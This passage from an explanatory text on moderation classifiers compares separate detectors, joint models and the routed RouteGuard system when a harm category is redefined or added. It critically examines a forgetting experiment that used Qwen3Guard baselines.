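The same difference applies when a platform redefines a category, for example by deciding that veiled threats now count as threats. Whatever the design, annotators first have to relabel the affected texts. With separate detectors, the engineer retrains the threat detector and resets its threshold. With a joint model, the engineer can retrain only the threat head, but if the encoder has learned to ignore veiled threats, the whole model needs retraining. In a system like RouteGuard, retraining the expert may not be enough, since the old router may still classify veiled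 threats as safe and never send them to the expert.

### RouteGuard's expansion experiment

Mo and colleagues tested how well RouteGuard handles new domains by adding agent safety, physical harm, social risks, cybersecurity and non-violent misconduct one after another. For each, they trained a new 0.6B expert, left the existing experts unchanged, and updated the router with a 20% sample of data from all available domains. For comparison, they fine-tuned single Qwen3Guard models of three sizes on each new domain in turn. The single models' category scores fell after these updates, while RouteGuard preserved its performance better.

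This comparison favours RouteGuard because its router was trained on old examples at every step and the single models were not. By the last step, the 20% sample would contain about 4,100 texts if it came from the full training set. Training the single models on the same texts might have prevented much of their forgetting, but Mo and colleagues did not test this. They acknowledge that their method depends on having some old data.

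Updating the router can make the system worse at detecting old categories, even when the experts are frozen. If the router stops sending some threats to the right expert, the system misses them even though that expert hasn't changed. After adding a category, the engineer would therefore have to test the old categories as well as the new one, as with a retrained joint model. A platform that has a joint model and urgently needs one new category could avoid retesting the old ones right away by running a separate detector alongside the joint model, then adding the category to the joint model at the next full retraining.
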